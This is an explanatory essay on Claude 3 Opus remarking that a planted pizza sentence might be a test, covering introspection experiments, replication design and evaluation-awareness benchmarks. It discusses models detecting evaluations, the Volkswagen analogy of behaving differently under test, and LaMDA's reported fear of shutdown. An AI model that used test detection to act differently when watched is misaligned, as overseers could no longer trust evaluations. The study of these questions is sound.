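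Training on a large part of the public web exposes a model to many accounts of people testing each other's attention. Survey designers include items such as "select 'strongly disagree' to show that you are reading this" to catch people who click without reading. Teachers give pupils paragraphs with one irrelevant sentence to cross out, and some hide a silly instruction in a long worksheet. Opus's phrase about "paying attention" fits these everyday tests. An engineer describing the needle test would be more likely to write about recall or retrieval.

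Opus could also have read about tests of language models. In *Landmark Attention*, published in May 2023, Amirkeivan Mohtashami and Martin Jaggi hid a random number in pages of repetitive filler and asked a model to retrieve it. They told the model in the prompt that the text contained hidden information and that a quiz would follow. The same month, Anthropic described a similar test when it announced a longer context window for Claude. Its staff had changed one line of *The Great Gatsby* to say that the narrator, Mr. Carraway, was a software engineer at Anthropic, and then asked the model to spot the difference. Both documents were online before August 2023, the cutoff for public web text in Claude 3's training data, though nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the data included them.

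Kamradt's test came too late to appear in those public pages. Anthropic states in the model card that it did not train the Claude 3 models on prompts or outputs from its users and customers, so the training data should also exclude any record of customers trying the needle test on Claude 2.1.

But the card gives no end date for the non-public training data. VentureBeat's suggestion that Opus had learned about needle tests in training could therefore be right even about Kamradt's version, but only if the non-public data covered it. The dates also don't rule out worksheets, surveys or the earlier retrieval tests, and Opus could have got the general idea from any of them.

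Training on feedback could have produced the remark without teaching Opus anything more about tests. Anthropic trained Claude with human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers, and with Constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the training. Suppose a rater compares two answers to a question about pizza. Both quote the same dubious line from a pile of startup essays, but only one warns that the line looks planted. Many raters would prefer the answer with the warning, since it is honest and might keep someone from relying on a joke. Enough choices like that would make such warnings more common, wherever the model first got the idea of a planted line.

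### Jim Fan's explanation

Fan, the Nvidia researcher, thought that people were reading too much into the remark. Marques reproduces his argument in *Artificial intelligence Claude 3 recognizes that it is being tested*. To turn a language model into an assistant, companies have human annotators write example answers or rank the model's own. Fan argued that these annotators are in effect playing the part of an AI, shaping its answers to suit what they find acceptable or interesting, and that the model learns to answer in the same way. So when it writes something that sounds self-aware, a person probably wrote something similar or ranked something similar highly. Fan concluded that the appearance of self-awareness is only a match to patterns in data that people created.

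The premise about annotators fits Anthropic's model card, which mentions both human feedback and paid contractors. The premise about role-play is plausible, but Fan gave no evidence for it in the post.

His comparison is weaker. He likened the pizza remark to the sophisticated answer GPT-4 gives when a user asks it a personal question. Developers can anticipate such questions and have annotators write answers. An annotator is much less likely to have written an answer for a sentence about figs planted among startup essays, and few would read hundreds of pages to do so. Opus must at least have generalized from other cases, and it had to work out for itself what the documents were about.

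If annotators wrote remarks about planted sentences, Opus may have been imitating them. If they only ranked the model's own answers, the model must have produced such a remark before anyone rewarded it. Ranking could then explain why these remarks became frequent, but they would have originated earlier in training.

Evidence from more recent models suggests that both stages matter. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared successive training stages of two open models, Olmo3-7B and Olmo3-32B. The researchers collected 3,000 answers per stage to prompts from an honesty benchmark and had another model judge whether each answer showed awareness of a test. Before any training on example answers, 0.5% of the smaller model's answers and 0.9% of the larger one's showed some sign of it. After that training, the figures were 3.7% and 3.4%. The judge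 rated nearly all of the added remarks weak or ambiguous.

This roughly fits Fan's account, since training on examples of how an assistant should answer made the remarks several times more common. But Heidari and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity differed somewhat between test prompts and ordinary conversations before that training began, so the annotators cannot have caused that difference. The comparison with Opus is loose, because the Olmo models are newer and probably learned from web pages written after the pizza story spread. The test prompts also differed in style from the real conversations, which may explain part of the internal difference.

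### Yacine Jernite's objection

Jernite, of Hugging Face, objected to how people framed the episode. He compared it to car manufacturers building engines that run cleanly for about as long as an emissions test usually lasts. Such an engine does well because its makers designed it with the test in mind, and nobody concludes that it is becoming aware. He thought it much more likely that something in Claude's training data or feedback had pushed it towards this kind of answer, and he wanted people to consider the most likely explanation first.

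This is sound advice about where to start. Anthropic did not say what in Opus's training might have encouraged the remark, and a claim about awareness needs that information first.

The engine comparison fits the recall score better than the remark, which did not affect the score. A model trained only for the needle test would be more likely to quote the sentence and stop. Jernite's point about feedback does not depend on the score, though, because raters may have liked such remarks in other settings.

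Cars also provide an example of a machine that can detect a test without being aware of anything, which complicates his point. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and switched on the full emissions controls only during those tests. The software had no awareness, as Jernite would expect, but the regulators had good reason to care that it could detect tests.

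### Learned patterns and correct inferences

Fan and Jernite were both arguing against self-awareness. Their explanations count against it but do not show that Opus failed to make an inference. Suppose a medical student learns from a textbook that a certain rash with a fever suggests measles. When she later sees a patient with both and suspects measles, she is applying a pattern that other people wrote down, but she is also drawing a conclusion from evidence. Wherever she learned the pattern, her suspicion is an inference if it depends on the patient's symptoms, so that a different rash would lead her to a different diagnosis.

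Part of Opus's reply clearly depended on the prompt. The testers drew a fresh selection of articles for each trial, so Opus could not have memorised that the pizza sentence clashed with them. But the guess about a joke or a test would suit almost any odd sentence, so Opus could have worked out the misfit for itself and then added a stock phrase.

To check whether Opus was weighing explanations or reciting, a tester could leave the pizza sentence in place, ask for anything unusual in the documents, and compare the answers with those to the original question. If Opus was weighing explanations, it should still point out the sentence but suspect a test less often, because the question no longer happens to match the one stray line. If it was reciting, it should guess that it is being tested about as often as it comments on the oddness. The new question would need careful wording, since a request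 to look for unusual things may itself sound like a test.

The tester could also vary the stray text. A cookie notice or half a photo caption is as out of place in an essay as the pizza sentence, but the obvious explanation is sloppy copying, and a model that is inferring the cause should give that explanation. Its explanation should also change when the prompt supplies a cause, such as a note that a faulty program had merged two folders, one of them full of recipes. A model that suspects a joke or a test in all of these cases is repeating a formula, even though the formula happened to be right about the pizza sentence.

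Experiments like this need many answers per condition and a count of false alarms, because a model that flagged every untidy document as a possible test would sometimes be right too.

Searching the training data would address Fan's explanation more directly. A near-copy of the remark in an annotator's answer would be strong evidence for recitation. Anthropic has published some of the human feedback data used to train Claude, so outsiders could begin there. Finding no match would prove little, though, while the rest of the data remains private.

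Conversation alone cannot distinguish a model that detects its own internal states from one that makes up a plausible report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes experiments on this problem, in which researchers planted representations of known concepts in a model's internal activity and measured how its reports changed. An experimenter with the same kind of access could study the related pizza case. They could try to find the activity that represents the match between the question and the needle, suppress it, and see whether the model stops guessing that it is being tested but still comments on the oddness.

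## Metacognition and self-awareness

Albert called the pizza remark "meta-awareness", Entrepreneur called it metacognition, and VentureBeat mentioned self-awareness. All three terms concern what a mind or a machine knows about itself. But a reader needs no self-knowledge to work out that the pizza sentence does not belong in the document, or even that somebody planted it there.

### What the terms mean

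Metacognition means monitoring or regulating one's own mental or computational processes. Psychologists usually describe it as a loop of monitoring and control. For example, a student reaches the bottom of a page, realises that she has taken none of it in (monitoring), and reads it again (control). Noticing that the pages are in the wrong order would not be metacognition, because it is an observation about the book rather than about her own thinking.

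Researchers use "metacognition" more loosely for language models. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, surveyed the field and found no agreed definition. Many papers apply the term to a model that simply reviews and revises its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly proposes asking of each finding what the model monitors, how anyone knows, and whether this monitoring affects what the model does next.

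Psychologists use "meta-awareness" to mean noticing what is going on in one's own mind, as when a reader catches herself daydreaming. Albert probably meant only that Opus was aware of the test as well as the question. That would be situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it is running in.

Self-awareness is knowing something about oneself as oneself. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. He knew that somebody was making a mess, but he stopped to deal with the sack only when he realised that he was that shopper. A language model could likewise have plenty of correct information about a product called Claude without connecting it to itself. Even when a model correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*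 points out, it may do so just because its developers trained it to.

Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is raw subjective experience, from access consciousness, which is the information available to a mind for reasoning, speech and deliberate decisions. One could argue that Opus had access to the fact that the pizza sentence was out of place, since it commented on this. But a spell-checker has access to misspellings in the same limited sense, and few people would take its underlining as a sign of experience.

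### The case for metacognition

Three features of the pizza reply make the best case for metacognition. Opus referred to its own attention, it commented on the task as well as doing it, and, judging by the published prompt, nobody had asked it to comment. A system that only retrieved sentences would not comment on its task or its attention, so perhaps Opus was monitoring its own work to some extent.

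The phrase "if I was paying attention" is weak evidence of self-observation, although it sounds more like it than the rest of the remark. It describes what a tester might want to know, and Opus did not report that it was attending closely or that its attention had slipped. A man who finds a silly instruction in his sister's homework could write that the teacher wanted to test if she was paying attention, without having monitored anyone's attention, including his own. Replacing "she" with "I" changes whom the teacher is testing, but it adds no observation of that person's attention.

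"I suspect" is a better candidate for metacognition because it states how strongly Opus held a belief. If Opus chose those words because it was unsure, it was monitoring its own uncertainty. But a person can often tell whether they believe something just by considering whether it is true. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) lists this procedure among philosophers' accounts of self-knowledge. Opus could have written "I suspect" after weighing only the evidence in the documents, or because guesses often begin that way.

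Psychologists would need many trials to assess Opus's metacognition. They ask people how confident they are in each answer and measure how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The result, meta-d′, partly reflects how easy the task was, so they divide it by d′, which measures performance on the task. The needle test is poorly suited to this method because Opus made only about six errors per thousand answers.

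Commenting on a task does not require self-monitoring either. An exam candidate can point out a misprint in question 7 without monitoring their own thinking. The evidence for self-monitoring would be stronger if the suspicion had changed what Opus did, for instance by making it look again for a better answer. Its last sentence, that the documents contain nothing else about pizza toppings, might reflect such a check. But the supplied opening line had already committed Opus to a quotation, so we cannot tell from the reply whether the suspicion would have affected its choice of answer.

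It matters more that nobody requested the remark. Russell, the Oxford researcher, told Live Science that a convincing demonstration must be spontaneous and not copied from someone else. The pizza remark was spontaneous, but whether Opus had copied it depends on the training data, as does Fan's explanation. Even an entirely original remark could be only about a document.

These features would be equally consistent with a model that monitors itself and with one that reads the prompt, has learned something about why people plant odd sentences, and writes "I" because assistants normally do.

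### The comparison with LaMDA

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that he believed the company's conversational model LaMDA was sentient. He published an interview that he and a collaborator had conducted with it over several sessions. Google said the evidence did not support his claim and dismissed him the following month. The episode became a standard warning against taking a model's words about itself at face value, so it is a natural comparison for the pizza story.

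The warning applies here too. Both models had learned from huge amounts of human writing, in which "I" nearly always comes from somebody with a mind. In both cases, an employee of the developer published an exchange that had struck him, and readers could not look inside the model to see what had produced its replies.

But the two models were responding to very different prompts. Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. LaMDA agreed, and later described feelings and a fear of being switched off. A model that has learned to continue conversations plausibly will tend to go along with a premise like that. Anthropic's testers asked Opus about a document, and it made no claim about feelings.

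People could also easily check Opus's claims about the document, whereas nobody could check whether LaMDA felt fear. LaMDA did make a claim that people could check, but it was false. It said it enjoyed spending time with friends and family, and it had neither. In launch week, users' prompts drew statements about consciousness and death from Claude 3, and those statements are much closer to the LaMDA case than the pizza remark is.

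### Activating a concept inside the model

A model's words about itself are better evidence when an experimenter knows what was happening inside it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic arranged this in the experiments he reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in October 2025. He set four conditions for calling a self-report introspective:

1. The report is accurate.
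2. It depends causally on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
3. That influence runs inside the model, and not through text the model has already written.
4. The model registers something about its own state before putting it into words, and does not just blurt out whichever word the state makes likely.

Lindsey worked with activations, the numbers that a model computes at each of its layers as it processes text. To find the ones associated with bread, he recorded the activations for a prompt asking about bread and subtracted the average for prompts about other words. The difference is a list of numbers, or vector, that roughly represents the concept. He then added it at one layer while the model worked on an unrelated prompt:

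new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector

The unrelated prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so in half the trials. It then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, named the right concept, and reported the detection before using the word. The order matters because injection makes a model more likely to talk about the concept anyway. A model that has already written about bread could infer the injection from its own text.

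Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect one.

To check whether injection simply made Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. He found no increase in yes answers. He also tested whether the model was claiming detections only so that it could mention the concept, by inviting it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials.

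One variation is closer to the pizza trial, in which nobody asked Claude 3 Opus about itself. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up. Injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised what was in its activations. If a newer model so rarely describes its internal state without a specific question, it would be surprising for Claude 3 Opus to do so unasked.

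Lindsey tested nine released models, including Claude 3 Opus. Some of the older models tended to refuse the task, so he also tested versions with different post-training meant to avoid refusals. That version of Claude 3 Opus detected injections significantly more often than it falsely reported them. The model that made the pizza remark may therefore have had some introspective ability, but this is not evidence that it used that ability on the pizza sentence.

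Lindsey did not directly demonstrate his fourth condition, and he did not try to settle whether models have human-like self-awareness or subjective experience.

### A word the model did not choose

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the out-of-place text was in the model's own answer. He showed the model a sentence about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall and asked what word came to mind. He then filled in "bread" as the model's answer, much as Anthropic's testers had probably supplied the first line of the pizza reply, and asked whether it had meant to say that. Models typically replied that it was an accident.

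That reply alone is no better evidence of introspection than the pizza remark. Any reader of the conversation could see that "bread" does not fit a sentence about a painting. So Lindsey repeated the trial and injected the bread vector while the model processed the sentence, before the supplied word. The text was the same, but the model now accepted "bread" as intentional and made up a reason involving a short story.

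Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, such injections made Opus 4 and 4.1 less likely to disown the supplied word, and some other models showed a weaker effect. Injecting an unrelated concept had less effect, and injecting the matching concept after the supplied answer did not produce a similar change. The model's judgement therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on how well the word fitted the text.

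### What the models are detecting

In Lindsey's main experiment, the model's internal state was unusual in all the trials with an injection and no others. A model that could detect only that something was odd would score as well as one that could detect that someone had altered its activations. Singh and colleagues separated these abilities with a third kind of trial, in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often called these trials injections, even when told to distinguish them. Singh and colleagues concluded that the models were detecting anomalies in general. They had no access to Claude's internals, so they could not run this test on Opus 4.1, which might do better.

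Singh and colleagues raised a related objection to an earlier test. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) labelled sentences according to the activations each one produced in a model. After seeing some labelled examples, the model could label new sentences, and the team took this as a sign that it could monitor its activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier with access only to the input did at least as well, so the model could have been sorting the sentences by meaning.

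Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable answers and Llama in 31.7%, with no false alarms in 80 control trials. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer, and about three-quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". The models seem to have detected something unusual and then guessed what it was.

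Some of the yes answers are doubtful too. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to answer yes when asked whether a different model had received an injection. At one of the better settings, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still consider the effect real at the better settings, because Qwen answered yes more often to the question about its own injection than to any control question. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), injection raised the probability of a yes by up to 39.1 percentage points for questions about introspection, but also by up to 25.8 points for unrelated questions that the model often gets wrong.

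In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, studied how a model detects an injection. They found that in the open model Gemma3-27B, features just after the injected layer respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise lead the model to answer no. Before its assistant training, Gemma claimed an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. The trained version made no false claims, but at a low injection strength it detected only 10.8% of injections. Disabling the part of its activity that drives refusals raised detection to 63.8% and false claims to 7.3%.

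Lindsey said in Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* that the ability "emerged without training", apparently meaning that nobody had trained the models for this task. In another open model, Macar and colleagues found that the ability first appeared during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Pairs from any single subject area were enough to produce some of the ability. Fan partly attributed the pizza remark to the same kind of training. A self-report can evidently come from that training and still depend on what is happening inside the model, so tracing a remark to human feedback does not prove it meaningless.

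### An injection test with the pizza sentence

Nobody set or measured Opus's internal state in the pizza trial, and the prompt alone could account for everything it wrote. Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests a way to address this problem. He injected a concept while a model processed an unrelated sentence, then asked the model either to say what word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence exactly. All nine models performed well above chance on both tasks.

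A tester could remove the pizza sentence from the startup essays and inject a pizza vector into the model's activations while it processes them. A model that can tell its own state from its input should answer that the essays do not mention pizza, even if it reports that pizza came to mind. If it instead describes a sentence about toppings, it has mistaken a change in its activations for part of the text. The models that Singh and colleagues tested made the opposite mistake when they mistook the prompt's influence for an injection.

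## Attempts to repeat the observation

Nobody appears to have published a controlled replication of the pizza trial, even though repeating it requires only the model, a prompt and someone to read the answers. Unlike injecting a pizza vector, it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

### What would count as a replication

A replication would give the same model the same needle, haystack, question and supplied opening line many times, and count the remarks by a rule fixed in advance. Reruns with another model or another needle can be informative, but they don't measure how often Opus makes the remark when given the original prompt. Opus might comment on the pizza sentence often even if GPT-4 never did. If Opus commented on a sentence about submarines, that would show only that its habit extends beyond pizza.

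Repeating the test on the public version of Opus may not test the same model that wrote the pizza reply, because Anthropic did not state which version wrote it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the public version as claude-3-opus-20240229, which dates it to 29 February 2024. Anthropic ran its catastrophic-risk tests on several versions of Opus, including some from earlier in training.

The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, is also unknown. At 0, a model nearly always picks the most likely token, so twenty runs of the same prompt produce much the same answer and provide little more information than one run. At 1, the model picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so its answers vary. Anthropic used a temperature of 1 for a reading-comprehension test in the same part of the model card, so it may have used 1 for the needle test too.

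Outsiders also don't know the exact question, the length of the text or the needle's position, so they would have to try a range of each. For lengths and positions, they could use the grid in *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024), which has 35 of each for most models, or 1,225 combinations. If Opus made the remark in 10% of runs, one run per combination would estimate that rate to within about two percentage points. It might also show whether Opus comments less often in longer texts.

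If Anthropic kept the answers from the original test, it could answer the main question with far less work. Its staff could search the answers for words such as "joke", "test" and "out of place", read the matches and publish the count.

### The informal reruns

On 6 March 2024, two days after the launch, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick posted a result that resembles the pizza-sentence one only superficially. Analytical IQ's *Has GPT-4 been dethroned?* reproduces his post. He had given Claude 3 the whole text of *The Great Gatsby* with a couple of alterations. In an earlier version of the test, for other models, the additions were an "iphone-in-a-box" and a laser lawnmower. He found Claude 3 much better than Claude 2.1, which had invented details, and not quite as good as Google's Gemini. The task was apparently to find what he had changed, so he was asking for comments on odd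 passages. He did not say how many times he ran the test.

The only rerun with a count of such remarks is on an unsigned blog. In Dataku's *Claude 3 Opus is the first model to genuinely worry me*, the blogger claims to have tested four kinds of needle ten times each. Opus supposedly called out the test eight times for a pizza sentence in a legal brief, four times for a revenue figure in a biology paper, once for a line about a protein in a chemistry paper, and never for a needle that fitted the surrounding text.

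That is the pattern one would expect if poor fit prompts the remark, but it is not usable evidence. The blogger published no full prompts, transcripts or counting rule, and classed the revenue figure as only a "mild" mismatch, although it is as unrelated to biology as pizza is to law. The post also misquotes Anthropic's example, giving a line about "an artificial test of my retrieval abilities" as roughly what Opus wrote, when no such line appears in the reply. The blogger tried GPT-4 Turbo on the same needles but reported only its recall, so the post does not show whether that model made similar remarks.

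Anthropic had a good opportunity to repeat the observation in June 2024, when it ran its own version of the needle test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports 99.7% recall, both overall and at 200,000 tokens, and does not mention any remark about a joke or a test. This is weak evidence that the newer model made none, because the addendum is short and includes no sample answers from the test, and its passage on the test covers only retrieval.

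The March 2024 discussions on X, Hacker News and LessWrong do not seem to have left a better record of attempts to repeat the observation. Dharna and colleagues later documented the story and set out to verify the historical accuracy of the anecdotes they collected, but this did not amount to a rerun, because confirming that Opus wrote the reply does not show that it would write another like it.

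### Why later needle tests do not fill the gap

Researchers have continued to hide sentences in long texts, sometimes with the same toppings. *CryptoX* (2025) hides three sentences, which name figs, prosciutto and goat cheese as secret ingredients of the perfect pizza. But its prompt forbids the model to add information from outside the text or repeat its findings, and requires a last line in a fixed format, which leaves a model that follows the instructions little room to speculate about whether the sentences are a joke.

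The prompt in *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) states that important information is hidden in the document and that a quiz will follow, so a model that mentioned a test would only be repeating what it had read. The prompt also supplies the first words of the answer, "The best thing to do in San Francisco is", so the model only has to finish the sentence.

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) uses a needle that consists of "The magic word is" followed by a long random string. The researchers chose it because most of their models came out after Kamradt published his test and might have been trained on text containing his needle. This makes the recall score more trustworthy, but a random string presented as a magic word looks much more like a test than an opinion about pizza does. They also lengthened the haystack by repeating the same text, which could be another sign of a test.

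A remark in any of these tests could easily have gone unread, because programs scored the answers. *Forgetting Transformer* uses GPT-4o to give each answer a score from 1 to 10. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* checks whether the answer contains the random string and how much its wording overlaps with the expected answer. The overlap measure could penalise a model for adding a comment. Anthropic found the pizza reply because its staff were reading samples.

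The worry about training data applies even more to the pizza sentence than to Kamradt's. The story has been on the public web since March 2024, so a newer model may recognise figs, prosciutto and goat cheese among startup essays as the famous example. Anthropic trained Opus before its reply was published, so Opus could not have learned from it. A similar remark from a newer model is therefore not a replication, even if the prompt is identical.

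### How many runs would be enough

Suppose that Opus makes a remark with probability p each time, and that the runs are independent. The probability of seeing no remark in n runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound for 20 runs is 0.139, so a user who tried the prompt 20 times and saw no remark could rule out a rate above about 14%, but not a rate of 10%.

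| Runs with no remark | Highest rate still compatible (95%, one-sided) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Twenty runs without a remark would be strong evidence that Opus does not regularly comment on the pizza sentence. If it did so in 40 of every 75 answers, the chance of that result would be less than one in a million. At 2 in 75, however, the chance would be 58%. A short rerun therefore cannot distinguish something Opus rarely does with that prompt from something it never does.

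One remark in 20 runs would give an even less precise estimate, with a two-sided 95% interval for the rate of about 0.1% to 25%. It would confirm little more than that the reply was not unique.

Screenshots on social media can also make the remark seem more common than it is, because people tend to post the interesting ones. If Opus made the remark in 2% of runs and 200 people each tried once, about four of them would see it. Those four would be far more likely to post than the other 196, so readers could conclude that Opus usually made the remark.

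### A sounder experiment

To learn what produces the remark as well as how often it appears, a tester should independently vary how well the needle fits the haystack, whether the question matches the needle, and whether the prompt includes the opening line. Two settings for each give eight versions of the prompt.

To test whether the pizza sentence's fit with the surrounding text matters, the tester could put it in startup essays and in a collection of food writing, and ask the same question each time.

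To vary how closely the question matches the pizza sentence, one question would ask about pizza toppings and another about startups. A third could fall between them by asking what to put on a flatbread, which matches the sentence in meaning but not in wording. Some of the questions Chroma used to test 18 models were of this kind.

Repeating the test without the opening line would show whether that line encourages the remark or only delays it. The model will probably refuse to answer in some of these trials, and the tester should count the refusals separately. If the model says it is refusing because the only relevant sentence looks planted, it has still made the remark.

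The needle should go between sentences. *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* places it there to keep the text natural. A needle that splits another sentence would look inserted regardless of its topic.

To count false alarms, the tester also needs texts with no needle, some clean and some containing ordinary stray text. If Opus suspected a test in 30% of answers with the pizza sentence and 25% without it, most of its apparent skill at detecting tests would come from a general readiness to suspect them. The prompt for these texts should sometimes omit the opening line, because it would lead the model to quote an irrelevant sentence and perhaps apologise for it.

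Readers of the answers should record separately whether the model states that:

1. the sentence does not fit the documents;
2. somebody may have put it there on purpose;
3. the purpose may have been a test;
4. the test is an evaluation of an AI model.

The original pizza reply meets the first three conditions but not the fourth. Dataku's single category, "called it out", could cover any of them. Two people should classify each answer without knowing which version of the prompt produced it, and the tester should publish their disagreements along with the transcripts.

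To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the remark rate from 10% to 20%, the tester would need about 200 answers per version, or 1,600 in all, plus answers for the texts without a needle. At 200,000 tokens each, the 1,600 prompts would total 320 million tokens, which would have cost about $4,800 at Opus's launch price of $15 per million input tokens. Texts a tenth as long would cost a tenth as much, so a cautious tester could start with those.

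### Access to Claude 3 Opus

Anthropic retired Opus on 5 January 2026. Requests to retired models normally fail, but Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* announced an exception. Paid users can still talk to the model on claude.ai, and developers can ask for access through the API, which lets a program send prompts directly. Anthropic wrote that it intended to grant these access requests liberally.

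The API is better than the chat application for a replication because it lets a tester set the temperature, write the opening words of the model's answer and send hundreds of prompts automatically. Anthropic also adds its own instructions in the chat application.

The obvious comparison models are harder to access. Anthropic retired Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Sonnet on 21 July 2025 and Claude 3 Haiku on 20 April 2026. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud, so some of these models may remain available there longer. If not, only Anthropic could still check whether the smaller Claude 3 models made the same kind of remark, since it has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models.

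## Evaluation awareness and how it is measured

Repeating the pizza trial would show how often Claude 3 Opus mentions a test. Measuring whether it can tell a test from ordinary use would also require real conversations for comparison.

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, and its ability to use that knowledge. This includes knowing that it is a language model and roughly when its training data ends. Evaluation awareness is the part of situational awareness that involves distinguishing tests from ordinary use, which researchers call "deployment".

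In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues built the Situational Awareness Dataset, an early benchmark for situational awareness, the broader ability that includes evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset as covering seven components of this ability. In one category, the model reads a short excerpt and must judge whether it comes from an evaluation or from deployment.

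People who say that a model knows it is in a test may mean any of four things:

1. The model mentions a test in its answer or its written reasoning.
2. It believes that it is in a test, in the sense that its later reasoning takes this for granted.
3. It identifies what the test is for.
4. It behaves differently because of the test.

A model can do some of these without the others, as people do in a fire drill. One office worker wonders aloud whether the alarm is a drill but walks downstairs exactly as she would in a fire. Her colleague is certain it is a drill, says nothing and stays at his desk. He may still be wrong about the drill's purpose, for example by thinking the fire officer is timing the evacuation when she is only checking the loudspeakers.

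In the pizza reply, Opus mentioned that it might be under test and guessed why. Its guess about "paying attention" was close, since Anthropic was measuring recall. The reply is weak evidence that Opus believed it was being tested, because it only suspected a test and also suggested a joke. The reply shows no sign of the changed behaviour that Mitchell worried about, since Opus quoted the right sentence.

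### Asking a model to sort transcripts

The most direct way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model transcripts of tests and of real conversations and ask whether each one was an evaluation. Li and colleagues ask up to five such questions about each transcript, then score the transcript by the share of answers that are "evaluation".

Researchers usually summarise the scores with the AUC (area under the curve, often written AUROC). This is the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one:

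AUC = (pairs in which the test scores higher + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs of one test and one real transcript

Suppose a model judges four transcripts, with these invented results:

| Transcript | True source | "Evaluation" answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | Test | 4 of 5 |
| B | Test | 2 of 5 |
| C | Real | 3 of 5 |
| D | Real | 1 of 5 |

Pairing each test transcript with each real one gives four pairs. A scores higher than both C and D, and B scores higher than D but lower than C. The model orders three of the four pairs correctly, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and perfect sorting would give 1.

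The AUC is less sensitive than accuracy to the wording of the question. A question that contains the word "evaluation" may make a model more likely to call any transcript an evaluation. If the wording adds one "evaluation" answer to every transcript in the table, the order of the scores stays the same, and so does the AUC. But if scores above one half are classified as tests, accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, although the model is no better at telling tests from other transcripts. Li and colleagues point out that the AUC only partly protects against this bias, because the wording might raise some transcripts' scores more than others.

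If tests are rare, a model with a high AUC can still be wrong most of the time when it flags a conversation as a test. Suppose it flags 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations. If the two are equally common, four out of five flags are correct. If only one conversation in 1,000 is a test, about one flag in 250 is correct.

Joe Needham and colleagues used this method in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). According to Li and colleagues, Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and tested nine leading models. The best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic transcripts, in which a model carries out a task with tools.

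*EvalDetectBench* is a newer version of the same approach, with 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Across 12 models, AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest among that company's models. The change from 0.83 to 0.89 does not measure a year's progress, because the transcripts and questions are different.

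A model's measured evaluation awareness depends on which questions it is asked. Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Li and colleagues chose the best set for each model from a list of 20, and found that using a fixed set could understate a model's AUC by up to 0.08. A model can also give contradictory answers about the same transcript when asked different questions. For two benchmarks made of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 nearly always answered "evaluation" when asked about the transcript's origin, but almost never when asked about the motivation behind it. It is hard to say whether a model that answers this way believes it is looking at a test.

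Another problem is that models write in different styles. Li and colleagues took real coding sessions by six models and had each model rate how test-like they all seemed. Every judge rated the sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like, by an average of 0.155 on a scale from 0 to 1. Authorship explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, though it should have explained none because all the sessions were real. A study that takes its tests from one model and its real conversations from another may therefore be partly measuring whether the judge can tell the two models' writing apart.

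The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, matched real and simulated sessions more closely. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) summarised tasks from records of the institute's staff using Claude Code, a programming assistant. They had models repeat the tasks in a simulated environment, then showed each model a real session beside a simulated one. Most models did worse than chance at identifying the simulation, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

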